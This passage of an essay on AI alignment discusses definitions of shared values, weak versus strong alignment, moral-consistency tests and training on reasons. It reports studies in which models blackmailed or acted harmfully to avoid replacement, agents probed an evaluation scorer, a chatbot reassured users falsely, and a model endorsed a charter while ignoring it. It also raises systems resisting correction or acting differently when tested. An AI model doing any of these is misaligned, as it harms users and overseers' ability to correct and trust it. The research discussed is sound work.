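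If p is 20 per cent and a is 10 per cent, mind-based methods would have to work more than half the time on systems that have minds. Believing that a is low isn't enough to show that they would. The formula also assumes that developers must choose one kind of method.

The same commenter asked why a method should fail on a zombie that is indistinguishable from a system with a mind. Worley replied that the two might behave alike in everything people had observed so far but diverge later. If so, engineers need to find the difference in how the two systems work that would make them diverge, and they can look for it without settling whether either has a mind.

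### Alignment between two agents

Worley has also tried to define what it would be for an AI system A to share the values of people, H. The simplest version compares utilities. For any two outcomes x and y,

if U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y), then U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y)

so the system never ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from people. As written, the condition also makes the system indifferent wherever people are indifferent, which Worley didn't intend. Worley rejects this version for other reasons. People's preferences aren't consistent enough to give them a utility function, and the two agents don't compare the same things, because each has only its own thoughts about the outcomes. The system has to go by its model of people. If that model has people preferring y to x, the system must prefer y as well.

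Worley points out that a system with a very crude model of people can meet this condition trivially. If a pool system represents the manager as caring only about a calm screen, it would count as aligned as long as it wanted a calm screen too. Worley therefore adds a second condition, that people's model of the system must represent it as preferring what they prefer. But people's models can be crude as well. If the manager sees only the screen, she may believe that the system wants what she wants, and both conditions could be met while a child drowns. The definition also needs to require that both models be accurate.

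Worley states the later versions in terms of conscious thoughts, but their conditions refer only to rankings and models, so the commenter's point applies to them too.

### Weak and strong alignment

On the opposite view, safety depends only on a system's capabilities and behaviour. An aeroplane's autopilot keeps passengers alive without representing that they exist. A system also doesn't need an inner life to cause harm, as Godfrey-Smith told Nautilus when discussing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

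The autopilot example comes from *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024). Khamassi and colleagues think it doesn't carry over to chatbots, because people ask chatbots for advice on matters that involve human values. They call a system weakly aligned if it behaves well only because of its instructions or programming. This can be enough for a value such as privacy, if someone can list the data to be protected. Strong alignment requires understanding what human values are, reasoning about what agents intend, and representing what actions cause. They argue that a system needs all three abilities to notice that a value is at risk when nobody has mentioned it. Dignity is their main example, because no list covers every way of violating it.

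In tests in 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all explained correctly why Kant thought it wrong to use a person merely as a means. Another prompt described a wealthy family on a picnic whose canopy is missing a pole, so they have two servants take turns holding up the corner. Asked how often the servants should swap, ChatGPT and Copilot proposed a timetable, while Gemini sometimes did and sometimes objected. In a third prompt, a man leaves fresh fish in his freezer, the power goes out for a week while he is away, and he returns wanting a recipe for the fish. Only Copilot warned straight away that the fish might be unsafe.

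The fish is a better test than the canopy, since people could reasonably disagree about whether holding up a canopy is degrading. Both tests used few prompts and chatbots that are now old. More recent models do well on at least one related task. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), frontier models wrote marking schemes for moral analyses of cases, and these included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes that people had written. But a request for a moral analysis makes it clear that something moral is at stake, as the question about Kant did, so this task doesn't test whether a model would identify a moral problem while finding a recipe.

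Khamassi and colleagues illustrate the missing ability with a version of Searle's room in which the person has only a dictionary of which words tend to follow which. This person might write fluently about freezers but be unable to work out that the fish had thawed. The comparison works only if language models have nothing more than this dictionary, and the experiments that changed "spider" to "ant" inside a model suggest that they sometimes have more.

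Khamassi and colleagues use "understanding" in a technical sense, such as having an internal model of causes. A system that has thoughts in the modest sense, but no feelings, could therefore be strongly aligned. It could also meet their three conditions and still do harm, as they acknowledge. A swindler, for example, understands other people's intentions very well. The three abilities help a system recognise a danger, but its response depends on what it wants or what its makers have trained it to do.

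### Predicting conduct in untested situations

A manager who knows that a lifeguard wants children to be safe can predict that she will deal with a loose drain cover, even though nobody has mentioned drain covers to her. Ascribing thoughts to an AI system would be just as useful for predicting its behavior if it behaved as consistently as she does.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine frontier models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that it should act now. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times. They didn't mark either choice as correct. A model had to make the same choice when only the wording changed, avoid switching back and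 forth as the situation became more serious, and not choose as if at random. In further versions, everyone involved agreed on one option, and the model was expected to choose it.

No model met these standards in all three jobs, and doing well in one didn't predict doing well in another. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment can't yet meaningfully apply to these agents. That conclusion is too strong, because a developer who controls the wording and limits the job may get reliable conduct from an agent that would be erratic elsewhere. The result also doesn't show whether the models have thoughts, since a leak alarm with a fixed threshold would be perfectly steady without having any thoughts about the leak. Prediction depends on whether a system's conduct is coherent, and ascribing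 thoughts to the system helps only as far as it is.

A model's explanations are a poor substitute for such tests. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) studied 13 models and found that some gave sophisticated moral justifications for choices that fitted much cruder reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, drawing on work by Haas and colleagues, describes the related "facsimile problem" of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. The two may look the same on familiar dilemmas, but they should lead to different answers on unfamiliar ones, where the developer most needs a prediction.

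Investigators already explain agents' actions in terms of aims. After investigating the Hugging Face incident, METR concluded in August 2026 that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. Such an explanation is useful if it also predicts other behavior, such as similar agents probing the scorer in evaluations where there are no answers to steal.

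### Calling a false statement a lie

People usually call a statement a lie if the speaker believes it is false and intends it to deceive. When the chatbot told a parent that ankle-deep water was safe, it lied only if it still believed the water was dangerous and intended to mislead. If it had no beliefs, it made an error. The remedy depends on which it was, because more facts about drowning may correct an error but won't help if the chatbot already has the facts and says something else to please the user.

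A developer can investigate this without calling it a lie. Suppose an internal state tracks the danger, affects the chatbot's other advice, and stays the same while the chatbot gives the reassurance. The developer should then look for whatever makes the chatbot agree with users. This explanation requires a state with content, which is a thought in the modest sense, but not consciousness. Showing that the chatbot intended to deceive would take further evidence.

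It may also be unclear whose belief counts. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents about Claude's values answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. If the network and the Claude character can differ in this way, a statement might be sincere for one but not the other.

### Training on reasons

Worley's second premise suggests a test. If engaging with a system's understanding is a distinct way to influence it, teaching a model why an action is right should have an effect that showing it examples of right actions doesn't.

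One method of this kind is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, engineers give a strong reasoning model a request and the relevant safety policies, and the model writes out its reasoning and a reply. They then train another model, or the same one, to produce that reasoning and reply from the request alone, so that it doesn't need to be given the policies each time.

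Kutasov and colleagues compared training examples with and without reasons. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down a chance to pursue its goal unethically. The model's rate of misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the assistant in the transcripts also explained its decision in terms of ethics and values. It fell to about 1 per cent with a much smaller set of transcripts, in which the assistant advised a user with an ethical dilemma but never faced one itself. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote this advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have, the rate was 19 per cent.

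Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. With a large enough collection, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The models that remembered the constitution best also tended to blackmail least, which the researchers take as evidence that the models had partly internalised it. However, training on more documents could improve memory and conduct separately, which weakens this evidence.

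In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught two copies of a small Llama model different explanations for the same cheese preferences, one based on affordability and the other on American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, such as one in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper things in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

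The same method reduced misconduct in larger models. The documents used for these models explained, among other things, why an AI system need not try to preserve its own existence. As before, a model received information that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful.

| Model | Before training | Examples with written reasoning | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
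| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column is based on the first stage of deliberative alignment. That method caught up on Qwen3-32B when given far more examples. Li and colleagues also compared two ways of expanding a short list of rules. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own policies to justify harm in 20 per cent of cases. Adding detailed sub-rules reduced this to 12 per cent, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2 per cent.

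Baines, Bostock and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026). They had models choose crews for trading ships. They trained some models first on documents about a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13 per cent, though the model still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation.

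Documents about the charter also had only a partial effect on compliance with rules that the final examples didn't cover, raising it from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without giving examples of anyone following them. In a version with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the more profitable crew.

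These results don't strictly contradict Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, so it encouraged the same behavior as the documents. Baines and colleagues added examples that encouraged contrary behavior, and they caution that their method may not match what companies do.

A model that recites a charter and ignores it may still understand it. In the same way, a new clerk might read the company's code of conduct but do what managers reward instead, and still be able to explain the code. The stress test does show that endorsing a value is poor evidence of being motivated by it.

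The cheese experiment is better evidence of understanding, since changing only the reason changed what the models did in areas the examples never mentioned. Something in each network seems to represent the reason and affect the model's choices, although association could also explain this if the models simply link affordable cheese with other affordable things. To treat a consideration as a reason, a model should also notice when it doesn't apply. Suppose engineers teach a pool-monitoring system that children under eight may not swim alone because they might not be able to stay afloat. A system that grasps the reason should also watch a ten-year-old who can't swim, and be less cautious about a seven-year-old in a drained paddling pool. None of these studies tested a model in quite this way.

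These methods also undermine Worley's division of influence into three kinds. Engineers teach a model reasons by adjusting its weights to predict text, which is an algorithmic method, and they judge the result by the model's behaviour. The training doesn't require them to assume that the model has a mind. Worley may still be right that working on a system's picture of the world and its values is more effective than rewarding good conduct case by case.

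### What a developer should do

A developer who is sure that a system has no thoughts should treat it as powerful machinery. The pool system should have a limited job, and an independent alarm should sound if it fails. Testers should vary the wording of its instructions as well as the events in the water. Its statements about the value of life should count only as evidence of what it tends to write. The developer can still train it on explanations if they improve its conduct.

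If the system does have thoughts, the developer should also find out what they are about. To do this, the developer should stage cases in which the screen doesn't match the water, and edit internal states to see which ones cause the system to act. The system may represent the test as a test and behave differently because of it, so the developer should allow for that too. If the system wants to keep its present aims, it may resist correction, so engineers should make sure they can change it before they give it more to do.

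Most developers will be unsure whether their systems have thoughts, so Worley's third premise is more useful to them than the conclusion. They can rely for safety on measures that work either way, such as limited permissions and independent alarms. They can also train the system on reasons and search for internal states, without depending on either. When looking for danger, it is safer to suppose that the system may have aims of its own, because missing a hidden aim could do far more harm than some unnecessary monitoring. But when deciding how much to leave to the system's judgement, it is safer to suppose that it may not understand its task, and to keep a lifeguard at the pool even if the system is meant to detect drowning children.
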